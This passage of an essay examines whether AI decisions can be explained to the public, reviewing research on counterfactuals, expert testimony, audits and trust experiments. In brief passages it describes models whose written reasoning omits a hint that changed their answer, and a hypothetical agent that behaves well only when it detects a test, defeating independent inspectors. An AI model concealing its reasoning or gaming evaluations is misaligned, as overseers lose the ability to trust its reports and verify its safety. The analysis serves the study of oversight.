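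An explainer who is confident about how many concepts she shares with her audience will persist for longer. If she has 300 concepts and knows that exactly ten are shared, each failure rules one out, so her chance of success rises from 3.3 per cent on the first attempt to 5 per cent after 100 failures. Truong and colleagues simulated explainers who knew 300 concepts and expected ten to be shared. The expected benefit of another attempt rose at first and fell later when the explainers were fairly sure of that estimate, but fell from the start when they were less sure.

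In the model, greater expertise can also make explaining harder. A specialist who knows 600 concepts but still shares ten with her listener needs about 55 attempts on average instead of 27. Her first attempt is also half as likely to succeed, so she may decide not to try. The same would apply to an AI system that explains itself if its knowledge grew while its overlap with the user stayed the same.

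### What the model leaves out

Truong and colleagues write that explanation is "sometimes impossible", but their model shows only that it may take too much time. If the explainer and listener share ten of 300 concepts, an explainer who keeps trying is certain to succeed by the 290th attempt. Explanation is impossible only if they share no concepts, and then the barrier is missing background knowledge, which the model was meant to set aside. When the barrier is time, a hospital can overcome it by paying the developer to spend longer explaining.

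Explaining a system to the public also takes less effort per person than explaining it to a single listener. A developer who needs 150 attempts to find a comparison that works for one patient can put it in a leaflet for thousands of others. Many of them will share enough everyday knowledge with that patient for the comparison to help.

The claim that greater expertise makes explaining much harder is also doubtful, because the result depends on holding fixed the knowledge that the specialist and listener share. If the specialist's knowledge and this overlap both double, the expected number of attempts rises only from about 27 to 29. In the model, the explainer never asks what the listener knows, though a good teacher would, and the listener learns nothing from failed attempts. The paper acknowledges that real explanations change what people know and leaves this for later research.

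Other assumptions in the model make explaining look easier than it is. The model assumes that the listener accepts any chain of links from a familiar concept to the new one, however long. A patient who nodded through 40 links might not have understood the result. The paper also notes that real knowledge has far fewer links than the model assumes, so a bad start can lead the explainer a long way from anything the listener knows. For both reasons, explaining a whole decision pathway is likely to be difficult.

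Truong and colleagues call trust "an inferior substitute for explanation". Someone who accepts a result on trust can't connect it with the rest of what she knows, so she can't easily adapt it to a new case or teach it to others. They also worry that language models will win people's trust with plausible but false explanations, and that people will then demand fewer real ones. But they see one advantage in trust, because people who accept only what they can connect with their existing beliefs may limit what they can come to know.

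Their claim that trust may be permanently necessary goes further than the model supports because, as they acknowledge, a user who can't get an explanation can also reject the result. They suggest that developers earn trust through a record of reliability in particular fields, much as people trust calculators.

They also say that communication between AI systems and people comes close to the ideal conditions they describe, because the systems have no reason to withhold information and can put tacit knowledge into words. The experiments on written reasoning suggest otherwise, because models often failed to mention a hint that had changed their answer.

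### How experts explain AI decisions at work

In *‘Let Me Explain’*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) studied what happens when experts have to present AI decisions they can't easily overrule. They compared loan consultants at a large German bank, seed sorters at a plant-breeding company and recruiters at a global consumer-goods firm. Between 2018 and 2025, they spent about 380 days observing people at work and held well over a hundred interviews and informal conversations with the experts and their clients.

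These experts knew about loans, seeds or job candidates but not about machine learning, and they found the AI decisions largely opaque. The study therefore does not directly test whether people who understand a model can explain it. It is still relevant because a member of the public is much more likely to hear about a decision from a loan consultant than from the engineer who built the model.

In 2017 the bank's managers handed loan decisions to an AI tool. When it rejected an application, the tool gave consultants a page of reasons, such as "unstable financial situation", that often made no sense to them. Consultants also feared that customers would think they were no longer needed. They kept the page out of sight and gave reasons based on their own experience. One said it was convenient to blame a new income threshold, because the customer had no way of knowing. In one conversation the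 researchers observed, a consultant insisted that a customer must have a bad entry in his credit history, although the customer said he had no outstanding debts.

Customers seldom argued, and some thought of trying another bank. Most applied for a loan only once or a few times over several years, so the consultants had little chance to learn that their explanations weren't working. The consultants were still explaining decisions this way when the fieldwork ended.

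The seed sorters began in much the same way. Machines now selected which seeds to keep, and the sorters told supply-chain managers that a batch had problems with colour or size, even if the machine had not rejected seeds on that basis. The managers objected that they needed more detail to decide which country to send a batch to. The sorters then studied the machines' images and worked out which patterns might mean late or uneven growth. They began reviewing the images with the managers at weekly meetings, and the managers used what they learned to answer buyers' complaints.

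Managers at the consumer-goods firm had often dismissed the recruiters' judgement, so the recruiters welcomed the AI tool and showed managers its personality scores. One manager asked whether a score of 59 was good or bad. The recruiters then spent four months working with the tool's developers to design a report that managers found much more useful. It compared each candidate with high- and low-performing employees and suggested interview questions.

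Mayer and colleagues conclude that explanations improved where experts met the same clients repeatedly and could learn what they needed. A comparison of three organisations that differ in many other ways can't prove this, but the complaints that came before each change make it plausible. But the study examined whether clients understood and accepted the decisions, which doesn't show that the explanations were faithful. For example, a manager can know that 59 is a low score without knowing whether low scorers do worse at the job.

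The bank's customers are the closest of these clients to the general public, and they received the worst explanations. But the consultants didn't understand the decisions themselves, had a motive to hide the tool's reasons and got almost no feedback, so the customers had little chance to show whether they could understand a good explanation. A bank could remove all three obstacles without making its customers any more expert.

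### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know why the bank refused her and what would change the decision, and has no use for the whole pathway. Gilpin and colleagues imagine telling her that she would have got the loan if she had made $1,000 more per month. This explanation is counterfactual because it describes how a different input would have led to a different output. It is also contrastive because it explains why she was refused instead of approved, so it can leave out everything that would have been the same in both cases.

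Software can find a counterfactual by changing the applicant's details slightly and rerunning the model until the decision changes. This tests the model's behaviour, so nobody has to translate or even understand the pathway. The resulting explanation is short, and it is true of the model as long as the software has tested that exact case. An expert can therefore sometimes avoid choosing between a faithful account that is too long and a short one that is false.

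*Show Me How* (2025), a study of counterfactuals for non-experts, lists three purposes they might serve: helping a person understand a decision, giving her grounds to contest it, and showing her how to get a different one. The study also reports that feasible suggestions are hard to generate because the software lacks knowledge of the person's circumstances. The software might find that a loan applicant would have been approved if she were five years younger. She can't act on that, but it could be a very good reason to contest the decision.

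Researchers have often assumed, without checking, that people find counterfactual explanations helpful. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) criticises this and describes a two-day study in which 41 people judged such explanations in realistic credit applications. It proposes that people consider whether they would accept a suggested change, as well as how far it is from their present situation. For example, moving to a different postcode may be a small change on the application but a very large one for the applicant.

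Experiments have given mixed results on which explanations help people understand a model. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared a group that saw no explanation with three groups that each saw a different kind: scores for the importance of each input, a counterfactual with a single value, or a counterfactual with a range of values. Only the group that saw a range understood the model significantly better than the group that saw no explanation. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) studied loan decisions and found that people understood counterfactuals less well than explanations based on the loan's features.

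One reason for the mixed results may be that people infer more from a counterfactual than it shows. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored requests for a higher credit limit. All nine understood from a counterfactual which changes the applicant would have to make together to reach a higher score. But seven also assumed that the facts in the counterfactual were the most important ones in the original decision.

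The factor named in a counterfactual explanation may not be the one that mattered most. The applicant might have lost most of her points for missed payments, but if a small rise in income would have been enough to change the result, the counterfactual would mention only her income. The people in the study correctly understood what she would have to change, but mistakenly took that to be the main reason for the decision. Showing them several explanations side by side didn't reliably correct the mistake, and some took the additional explanations as confirmation.

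### Help from language models

Language models can now cheaply write explanations for individual readers, which could ease the shortage of experts' time. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), a randomised study by Google, tested how well a language model could simplify difficult texts in fields such as medicine, law and aerospace. Among 4,563 participants, those who read the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on comprehension questions. The gain is small, but the study tested understanding directly rather than relying only on participants' own sense of how well they had understood.

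In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested explanations of AI decisions more directly. They showed 128 people seven charts of the kind specialists use to explain a model, such as a heat map of a circuit board with a suspected defect. Each participant saw the charts both with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol explaining how to read the chart and what it meant in that case. On a five-point scale, the texts raised people's agreement that they understood the model from 3.61 to 3.96 and their trust in its prediction from 3.76 to 4.01.

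The trial didn't test whether participants understood the charts correctly. The texts may have helped, or they may have sounded sensible enough to create an illusion of understanding. Truss and colleagues accept that their results fit both possibilities. Most participants also had a university degree and used AI at least weekly, so the results may not apply to the general public.

Xuan and colleagues measured correct understanding in a trial with 316 people. They built an assistant based on a language model to correct the mistakes seen in their interviews. When someone asked a question that the explanation on the screen couldn't answer, the assistant told them why and showed them one that could. Separate programs calculated the explanations from the credit model, so the language model didn't have to generate them itself.

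Participants studied explanations for two applicants, with or without the assistant, and then answered ten questions about two new applicants without its help. For six of the questions, the right answer was that the explanation didn't contain the information. Among participants who saw a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the score, those who had studied without the assistant answered 49.3 per cent of the questions correctly, and those who had used it answered 76.0 per cent correctly. Others saw curves of how the score would change with each fact, and for them the assistant raised accuracy from 40.1 to 72.0 per cent.

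They had spent an average of just over seven minutes with the assistant. They also did better on the questions that the explanation answered, so they hadn't just learned to say that they couldn't tell. But they still got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong, the credit model had only six inputs, and the trial didn't include counterfactuals. Even so, the trial is good evidence that laypeople can learn to read an explanation fairly accurately in minutes if someone or something corrects their misunderstandings.

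### How far the premise holds

Experts can't convey the full decision pathway of a large neural network to the public because it has far too many steps for most people to follow, even if the experts are honest and teach well. If clarity meant knowing the full pathway, it would be true that these systems can't be explained to the public.

People often need only a small part of what experts understand about a system. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal may need to know only that the model would have approved her if she were younger. A patient with scarred lungs may need to know only that the model often misses tumours in lungs like hers. Experts who understand the model can find such facts and state them in a sentence. The premise that experts cannot explain the system to the public is weak in these cases, and Cartwright is right to warn against letting users believe they should accept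 decisions without question because explanation is so difficult.

Some purposes require an explanation of nearly the whole pathway. If the patient wanted to confirm for herself that the scan model has no hidden fault, no short explanation would be enough, because the fault might lie in a part it left out. She would have to rely on experts who had checked the model.

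## Can the public rely on experts and institutions instead?

A patient who can't check an AI model that reads medical scans can ask whether somebody competent has checked it, as she already does with medicines and aircraft. If this also works for AI, her trust can be warranted even if she doesn't understand how the model reaches its decisions, provided she has good evidence about the people who examined it.

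### Good reasons at second hand

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could look into any one of them but not all of them, and he suspects that he lacks the mathematical ability to assess the evidence for relativity. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If a patient has good reason to think that her doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, she has good reason to accept it, even if she couldn't follow the doctor's reasoning. He adds that if she insisted on thinking for herself, she would only replace a tested opinion with a crude one.

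On Hardwig's view, the patient has evidence about the doctor, not about the disease. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects the idea that people who believe something on testimony have no evidence for it. Whether or not we call the patient's reasons evidence for her belief, they depend on the doctor's reasons. Hardwig adds that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the necessary evidence. If the patient trusts the hospital, the hospital trusts the regulator and the regulator trusts a manufacturer that never tested its model, the chain gives the patient's belief no support.

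The evidence needed depends on the claim that people pass along the chain. For the claim "The model reasons soundly about scans like yours", someone at the end of the chain must understand the decision pathway. For "The model finds 94 of 100 tumours in patients like you", someone only has to have counted the tumours it found and missed. Experts can vouch for both claims under unexplainability, but only for the second under irreducible opacity.

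### Choosing whom to believe

Hardwig says that a layperson can find the right expert by asking other experts, but he admits that this only extends her dependence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers the harder case of two experts who disagree. Suppose one engineer calls the hospital's scan model safe and another calls it dangerous. The patient could try to settle the dispute herself, but even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique of Goldman, regards this as extremely unpromising. Or she could try to judge the engineers by the five things Goldman suggests: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and ratings, their interests and biases, and their past records.

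Arguments lose the most value when experts can't share their reasoning. Goldman accepts that laypeople can rarely assess technical claims, but thinks they can learn something from watching experts debate. If one engineer answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, although a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. If neither engineer can explain the objections in words laypeople understand, laypeople can't tell whether an objection has been answered or evaded.

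In *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, Boyd (2023) points out another problem. Laypeople identify experts partly by the reasons they give and how they respond to criticism, so an expert who gives no reasons is hard to distinguish from someone who has none. One of his examples is a report by the consulting firm McKinsey, which estimated that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the world economy. The report cited a "proprietary database" and more than 100 experts, none of whom it named. McKinsey could presumably have disclosed more, while an engineer may be unable to explain how a neural network works. In both cases, the public sees a claim with little explanation. The engineer can reduce the problem by publishing what she can explain, such as which cases she tested and how often the model failed.

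The agreement of other experts remains useful, but only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose that inspectors approve 90 per cent of safe models and 10 per cent of unsafe ones, and that the patient initially thinks the scan model is as likely to be safe as not. One approval is nine times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, so her confidence should rise from 50 to 90 per cent. If a second inspector approves the model, her odds should be multiplied by this ratio, which Goldman derives from the rules of probability:

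P(second approves, given that the first approved and the model is safe) ÷ P(second approves, given that the first approved and the model is unsafe)

If the second inspector works independently, the ratio is again nine. The odds become 81 to 1, and her confidence rises to almost 99 per cent. If he copies the first inspector, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and her confidence stays at 90 per cent. Goldman shows that partial copying can be just as uninformative, as when an inspector approves 80 per cent of both the safe and the unsafe models his colleague approved. His approval adds evidence only if he is more likely to reject an unsafe model that his colleague missed than a safe one.

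Interests are often easier for a layperson to investigate. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Bias might not explain the whole difference, since companies may have backed more promising drugs, but readers would still have been right to treat the company-funded studies with more care. A patient who knows nothing about neural networks can likewise ask who paid the inspector of an AI model that reads scans.

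Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence of their reliability. Most people can't predict a solar eclipse, but anyone standing in the right place can see whether an expert's prediction comes true. Similarly, a hospital can publish an inspector's forecast of a model's error rate and later check it against confirmed diagnoses. This works well for errors that are common and soon come to light, but not for rare disasters.

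### Can a model have credentials?

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, proposes that an opaque AI system could count as an expert in the way a medical specialist does. Patients can't follow a specialist's reasoning, she argues, but they trust specialists because medical boards and licensing bodies verify their expertise. She thinks people want transparency in AI mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, so another good sign could replace it.

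Her proposal is stricter than it sounds, because it would allow an opaque model in an important decision only if neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the intended scale, no transparent model could practically do it as well, and nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available. She adapts these conditions from Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an expert. COMPAS, the courts' tool for predicting reoffending, would fail this test because Rudin's three rules predict it about as well.

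Examiners can't test an AI model that nobody understands as thoroughly as they test doctors. Goldman says that certifying bodies check whether a trainee has mastered the methods of the field as well as its accepted facts. An examiner can ask a trainee surgeon why she would operate, and can fail her for giving a correct answer for an alarming reason. With a model that nobody understands, examiners can mark only the answers, so its certificate is no more reliable than a test of its behaviour.

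Another difficulty, which Ross raises herself, is that medical boards earned their authority over a long history, while AI has a short and "checkered past". She speculates that people might measure a model's experience in epochs (complete passes through its training data) instead of years. But a board's history is valuable because patients could see how the doctors it approved performed, and epochs measure only how long a model was trained. She also suggests that developers build several opaque models, with different designs and training data, and see whether they agree. This suggestion is much better, since it aims at the independence that Goldman requires, but Ross doubts that enough such models exist yet for many important tasks.

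### Trusting the rules instead of the machine

Few people will investigate the inspectors of every AI system that affects them, and often they don't know that a system is involved. Knowles and Richards (2021) base their account of public trust on this in *The Sanction of Authority*. They argue that most of the public are people subject to decisions that AI has influenced, rather than users who choose an AI system. Since these people can't judge each system separately, they can only trust or distrust the rules and enforcement around AI as a whole.

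Following the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards say that such an arrangement needs three things. It needs a shared language, so that auditors agree on what would count as evidence that a system is fair. It needs norms that are visibly enforced, because rules lose their authority if those who break them go unpunished. And it needs people with the power to enforce those norms, who are themselves subject to checks.

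Documentation connects the three. A developer records how it tested a model, how well the model performed, what data it learned from and what it is for. Knowles and Richards doubt that the public could use such records, which others have compared to food labels. They want outside auditors to read the records, compare each system with earlier decisions, much as judges use case law, and impose sanctions. Suppose the developer of the scan model records that it tested the model only on adults, and an auditor finds a hospital using it on children. The regulator makes the hospital stop and announces it. A patient who hears the news learns that someone is checking how hospitals use the model, though she learns nothing about the network itself.

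They conclude that explanations of a system's inner workings have "no direct role" in promoting public trust. They even expect such explanations to reduce trust, because explaining a model to the patient implies that she is responsible for judging it. They think the public should still be able to challenge AI decisions in court, but that knowing why somebody judged a system good enough would help more with this than a simplified account of how it works.

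Their position on experts is different. They say a system should have no part in a decision if nobody can explain to the relevant experts how the system reaches it. They therefore reject the strict reading of the claim about warranted trust, that each person must understand for herself how the system decides, but accept the loose reading, that somebody must. Anyone who cites them to show that trust does not require clarity is leaving out this condition.

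### Testing "social" explanations

In *Social Explainability of AI*, Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues tested whether people trust a system more when told about the safeguards around it. They first asked 24 people in discussions what they wanted to know about AI, then showed 350 people in Britain online advertisements with different explanations of why the advertisement had appeared. The technical version gave percentages for the factors behind the choice, such as 20 per cent for search history. The social versions promised to protect the person's data or said that the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, had certified the system. Some also gave a simple reason, such as the person's earlier search for carpentry tools.

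Participants rated from 0 to 5 how confident they were in the system and how much they liked using it for decisions, and the average was only 2.32. No type of explanation did best for everyone. The effect depended strongly on how participants rated their own digital skills. Those who called their skills excellent trusted the system more after a technical explanation, while those who called them satisfactory trusted it less after a technical explanation than after a social one. Adding the simple reason to a social explanation raised trust, whether that explanation was a statement about certification or a promise about privacy.

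The result for less skilled participants supports Knowles and Richards, since percentages seem to have put these people off. But the benefit of a simple reason counts against their view that the public needs no account of how a system works. Neither finding is firm, because the less skilled group contained only about 62 people and the stakes were low. Nobody saw an advertisement without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations raised trust at all. It also didn't measure whether participants' trust was warranted. They couldn't check whether the regulator had certified anything, and a false statement would presumably have worked as well as a true one, a danger that Kroeger and colleagues acknowledge.

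### Different explanations for different roles

Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, try to combine explanation with oversight in a three-stage framework they call LoBOX. An organisation first removes avoidable opacity, then limits the use of whatever remains opaque, and finally asks people to trust the institutions that supervise the system. The organisation returns to the first stage as the technology and people's expectations change.

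At each stage, the explanation depends on the recipient's role. Developers and auditors get technical detail for finding faults, while laypeople get plain reasons that help them contest a decision. Herrera and Calderón imagine a welfare agency that uses an algorithm to reject applicants without telling them why. An audit finds unclear language, missing documents and no way to appeal. The agency then gives specific reasons, cites the relevant rules and opens an appeal process, although the algorithm remains complex. In a second example, even the developers of a chest X-ray model can't interpret it. The hospital doesn't let the model act alone, records each diagnostic decision and lets patients consult a human expert.

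This division of labour is sensible, and the welfare example shows that much of what people call opacity is bad administration. The framework is weaker on the X-ray model. Herrera and Calderón compare trust in AI to trust in vaccines, which people accept without knowing the biochemistry. But immunologists know a good deal of that biochemistry, whereas nobody understands the X-ray model. A hospital's rules can limit the harm the model does, and an appeal can correct a mistake that somebody notices, but evidence that the model is usually right still has to come from tests. The framework also gives developers a reason to call opacity unavoidable when it is only expensive to remove, so someone independent should decide whether it is unavoidable.

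### What people say would make them trust AI

The largest recent survey of trust in AI, covering 47 countries, found that 46 per cent of people are willing to trust AI systems and about half feel they don't understand AI or when it is used (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 2025). People who know more about AI tend to trust it more, but safeguards also seem to matter a great deal. In the full report, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 83 per cent said they would be more willing to trust a system that had assurances such as monitoring for accuracy, human power to overrule it and clear accountability. The most popular assurance was a right to keep one's data out of the system (86 per cent), and the least popular was approval by an independent third party (74 per cent).

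The report also found a correlation of 0.67 between trusting AI and believing that current laws and safeguards are adequate. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) The same team's earlier survey of 17 countries, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), compared several influences on trust in one statistical model. Confidence in safeguards and institutions had the strongest association, ahead of people's knowledge of AI.

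These figures favour Knowles and Richards over the view that people distrust AI mainly because they don't understand it. But surveys like these can't show that better laws would increase trust, since people who are generally hopeful about technology may approve of both AI and its regulation. Although 43 per cent of people considered existing safeguards adequate, 83 per cent didn't know of any law, regulation or policy in their country that applied to AI, so at least some of those who were satisfied must have been judging rules they had never heard of. Their trust might not change if their government repealed those rules, so by the causal test of Jacovi and colleagues it isn't warranted, however good the rules are.

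Only 29 per cent of American respondents to the Melbourne survey thought the safeguards adequate. More recent polls suggest continued unease. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64 per cent of American adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent think AI is developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compares five surveys, all of which had that result. These polls measure worry but not its causes, so they don't show whether stronger oversight would reassure Americans.

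### Assessors inside the companies

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders examine their work from within. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic has given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared these staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

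A month later, OpenAI described agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability start-up Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements give experts some of the access that ordinary customers lack and that investigators needed to replay the Claude Mythos 5 incident. The right to publish matters just as much to the public, because an assessor who finds a problem but can't report it gives outsiders no reason to trust or distrust. Delaying publication to protect a trade secret may be harmless, but a warning that arrives after a model's release may come too late.

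The comparison with bank examiners makes the new arrangements look stronger than they are, however, because bank examiners work for authorities that can order a bank to change its conduct, and METR has no such power. The companies also chose to admit the assessors, who have some reason to be tactful if they hope to keep their access. Knowles and Richards argue that public trust should rest on the power of the institution and not on the goodwill of the companies it oversees. By that standard, embedded assessors can give a regulator useful facts but can't replace one. METR's assessments of the two companies are also less independent of each other than assessments by separate organizations would be, because a flaw in METR's methods could affect its conclusions about both.

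### When the inspectors fail

Kroeger and colleagues point out that most people board planes without knowing how planes fly or who the pilot is. Passengers rely on engineers who understand the machine, regulators who certify it and investigators who publish the causes of crashes. They can also see for themselves that crashes are rare. Aviation is therefore a strong example of trust that depends on experts, but it also shows how such trust can fail.

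Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, false readings from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US House transport committee's final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (September 2020), found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, who had conflicts of interest. Boeing also knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic, but didn't tell the FAA.

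Boeing's engineers could explain how the software worked, so Hardwig's chain did end in people who understood it, but what they knew didn't reach the people who had to act on it. Having experts who understand a system is therefore not enough, since they also need independence and a duty to report what they find. Being able to explain the software did help after the crashes. Investigators traced them to a particular design, and the FAA kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months while Boeing changed it. If a neural network had pushed the nose down, it might have been much harder to establish why, or to show that a new version would not do the same.

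Regulators can also fail because they lack staff or skill, even if nobody has captured them. AI companies can pay far more than governments for the few people who understand large models. Di Nucci (2025), in *Trusting Experts?*, argues that someone bought by a drug company is no longer a true expert. That may be a reasonable definition, but it doesn't help a patient who can't tell which experts have been bought. Public disclosure of funding, limits on moving between regulator and company, and penalties for hiding test results would help her more.

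Honest experts may also disagree, as Amodei and Nanda do about whether interpretability will detect deception reliably. A majority of experts is a poor guide if most of them trained together or work for the same few companies. When experts disagree seriously and the potential harm is great, a layperson may have good reason to distrust a confident claim of safety, because she can see that the question is unsettled even if she can't say which expert is right.

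The most basic objection comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues in her Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust* (2002), and later talks that the aim should be to place trust in those who deserve it, not simply to increase trust. To do this, people need evidence they can assess. If a patient is given a certificate she can't interpret, from a body she has never heard of, she has to decide whether to trust the certificate instead of the model. Publishing thousands of pages of documentation would not solve this problem either.

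O'Neill's demand is easier to meet for institutions than for neural networks. A layperson can understand who pays an auditor, whether the auditor may publish without permission, how often it has rejected a system, and what happened to the systems it approved. A journalist or patients' group can check these facts for people who don't have time. The public therefore needs some clarity about the people who vouch for a system, but not about the system's decision pathway.

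### What the experts have to go on

If experts understand the scan model but can't explain it to the patient, good institutions can give her nearly everything she needs. The experts can check whether the model depends on pen marks, predict where it will fail and tell the regulator. Her trust is warranted if she has good evidence that the experts are competent, independent and free to speak.

If nobody understands the model, the same institutions can tell the public only what testing has shown. That may be enough for the scan model, as it was for aspirin. Knowles and Richards' rule is that an AI system should take no part in a decision unless someone can explain it to experts. In that case the rule is too strict, because it would exclude a model whose benefits a careful trial had established. The rule is much more reasonable for an AI agent that can recognise when it is being tested.

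Adding inspectors would help little with such an agent. Suppose it behaves well whenever it detects a test, and every inspector uses tests it can detect. After the first inspector approves it, the second will approve it if it is safe, and almost certainly also if it is dangerous, so Goldman's ratio is close to 1. The public would learn little more from the approval of ten honest laboratories than from the approval of one. To add anything, an inspector would need evidence with different weaknesses, such as records of the agent's conduct in real use or a reliable view of its internal workings.

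## Do explanations make people trust AI more?

If people trusted AI systems only when they understood them, nobody would depend on a system that came without an explanation. Researchers have tested this many times by giving only some people an explanation, then comparing how much each group trusts the system. These studies measure trust whether or not it is warranted. They are also better evidence about explanations than about clarity, since a person can read an explanation and still not understand the system.

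### A weak link on average

In the meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) statistically combined the results of 90 studies. They found a correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two things have in common, so explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. The rest comes from other factors, such as the task, the person and measurement error.

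The narrow interval applies only to the average correlation. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78 per cent of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance. Calculated from their figures, the standard deviation of the true correlations is about 0.095. If the correlations follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. Explanations therefore seem to go with a good deal more trust in some settings and hardly any more in others.

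A correlation of this size doesn't show whether explanations are necessary for trust. Suppose 100 people use a model with an explanation and 100 use it without one. If 60 people in the first group trust it and 40 in the second, the correlation is 0.2. If eight people in the first group trust it and nobody in the second, the correlation is also about 0.2. Explanations could be necessary for trust in the second case but not in the first, where 40 people trusted the model without one. Telling the cases apart requires knowing how many people trusted the model without an explanation, which the correlation alone doesn't show.

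The analysis also has weaknesses. Atf and Lewis searched only computer science publications from 2017 to 2024 that used both the words "explainability" and "trust", so they probably missed much of the work in psychology and medicine. Thirty of the 90 studies measured trust through methods such as interviews and observation, whose results are hard to turn into a correlation. Elsewhere, the paper gives a different result for the same analysis, 0.194. The correlation also doesn't show that clarity causes trust, because people who already like a system may rate it as both clearer and more trustworthy. Overall, the analysis suggests that the link is real but weak.

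### When the result is a disappointment

An early experiment suggests one reason the effect varies so much. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 people taking an online course in which students graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned each learner to one of three versions of the results page. The first gave only the final grade, the second added a short description of the adjustment, and the third also listed the original grades and showed how the algorithm had changed them.

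Learners who received roughly the grade they expected trusted the system about equally whichever page they saw. Among those who received a lower grade than they expected, trust on a scale from 0 to 6 averaged 3.02 for those who saw only the grade, 3.72 for those who also read the description, and 2.77 for those who saw the grade, the description and the original grades. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures may have confused people or drawn their attention back to the disappointing result.

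It is plausible that people examine an explanation more closely when a decision goes against them. But each version had only 30 to 39 readers, and fewer still were disappointed. One of the four questions in the trust score asked how well learners understood the grading, so a description could raise the score without making anyone more willing to depend on the system. The experiment is stronger evidence that more information can reduce trust than that there is an ideal amount.

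### Seeing the whole model

Most experiments give people an explanation without checking whether it helps them understand the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) checked this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. The model added up a fixed amount for each feature of an apartment. Some participants saw a model with two features, and others saw one with eight. Half of them could see these amounts, while for the other half the model was a black box. All the versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

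The researchers tested understanding by asking participants to guess what the model would predict. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model guessed much more accurately than anyone else, so they did have more clarity. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. In the first experiment, they said they were slightly more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference didn't clearly reappear when the experiment was repeated with lower prices.

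The black-box groups also relied on the model. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of it made better estimates than people without a model, and they would have done even better by accepting its predictions.

Seeing how the model worked even made one kind of mistake harder to correct. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the $350,000 figure still stayed closer to the bad prediction than people with a black box did. The researchers suspected that the figures had distracted people from how unusual the apartment was. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out that an apartment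 was unusual essentially eliminated the clear model's disadvantage.

In the pneumonia case, a doctor who read the model's rule about asthma could see at once that it was dangerous. That doctor was examining the rule itself, while the people pricing apartments were judging one case after another, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Seeing inside a model may therefore help someone who audits it more than someone who uses it under pressure. A user may gain more from a warning that a case is unlike those the model handles well.

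### Explanations compared with results

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared how trust was affected by explanations and by finding out whether the AI had been right. In two experiments, 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing the AI's. Some also saw a chart of the facts that most influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each prediction what the couple had done.

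The researchers measured trust by behaviour, using a quantity called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) ÷ (AI's prediction − first prediction)

If someone first puts the chance of a second date at 40 per cent, sees that the AI puts it at 80 and changes her estimate to 60, her weight of advice is 20/40, or 0.5. It would be 0 if she ignored the AI and 1 if she adopted its prediction. Strictly, this measures reliance rather than trust, though participants earned more for accurate predictions and so had some reason to care about the result.

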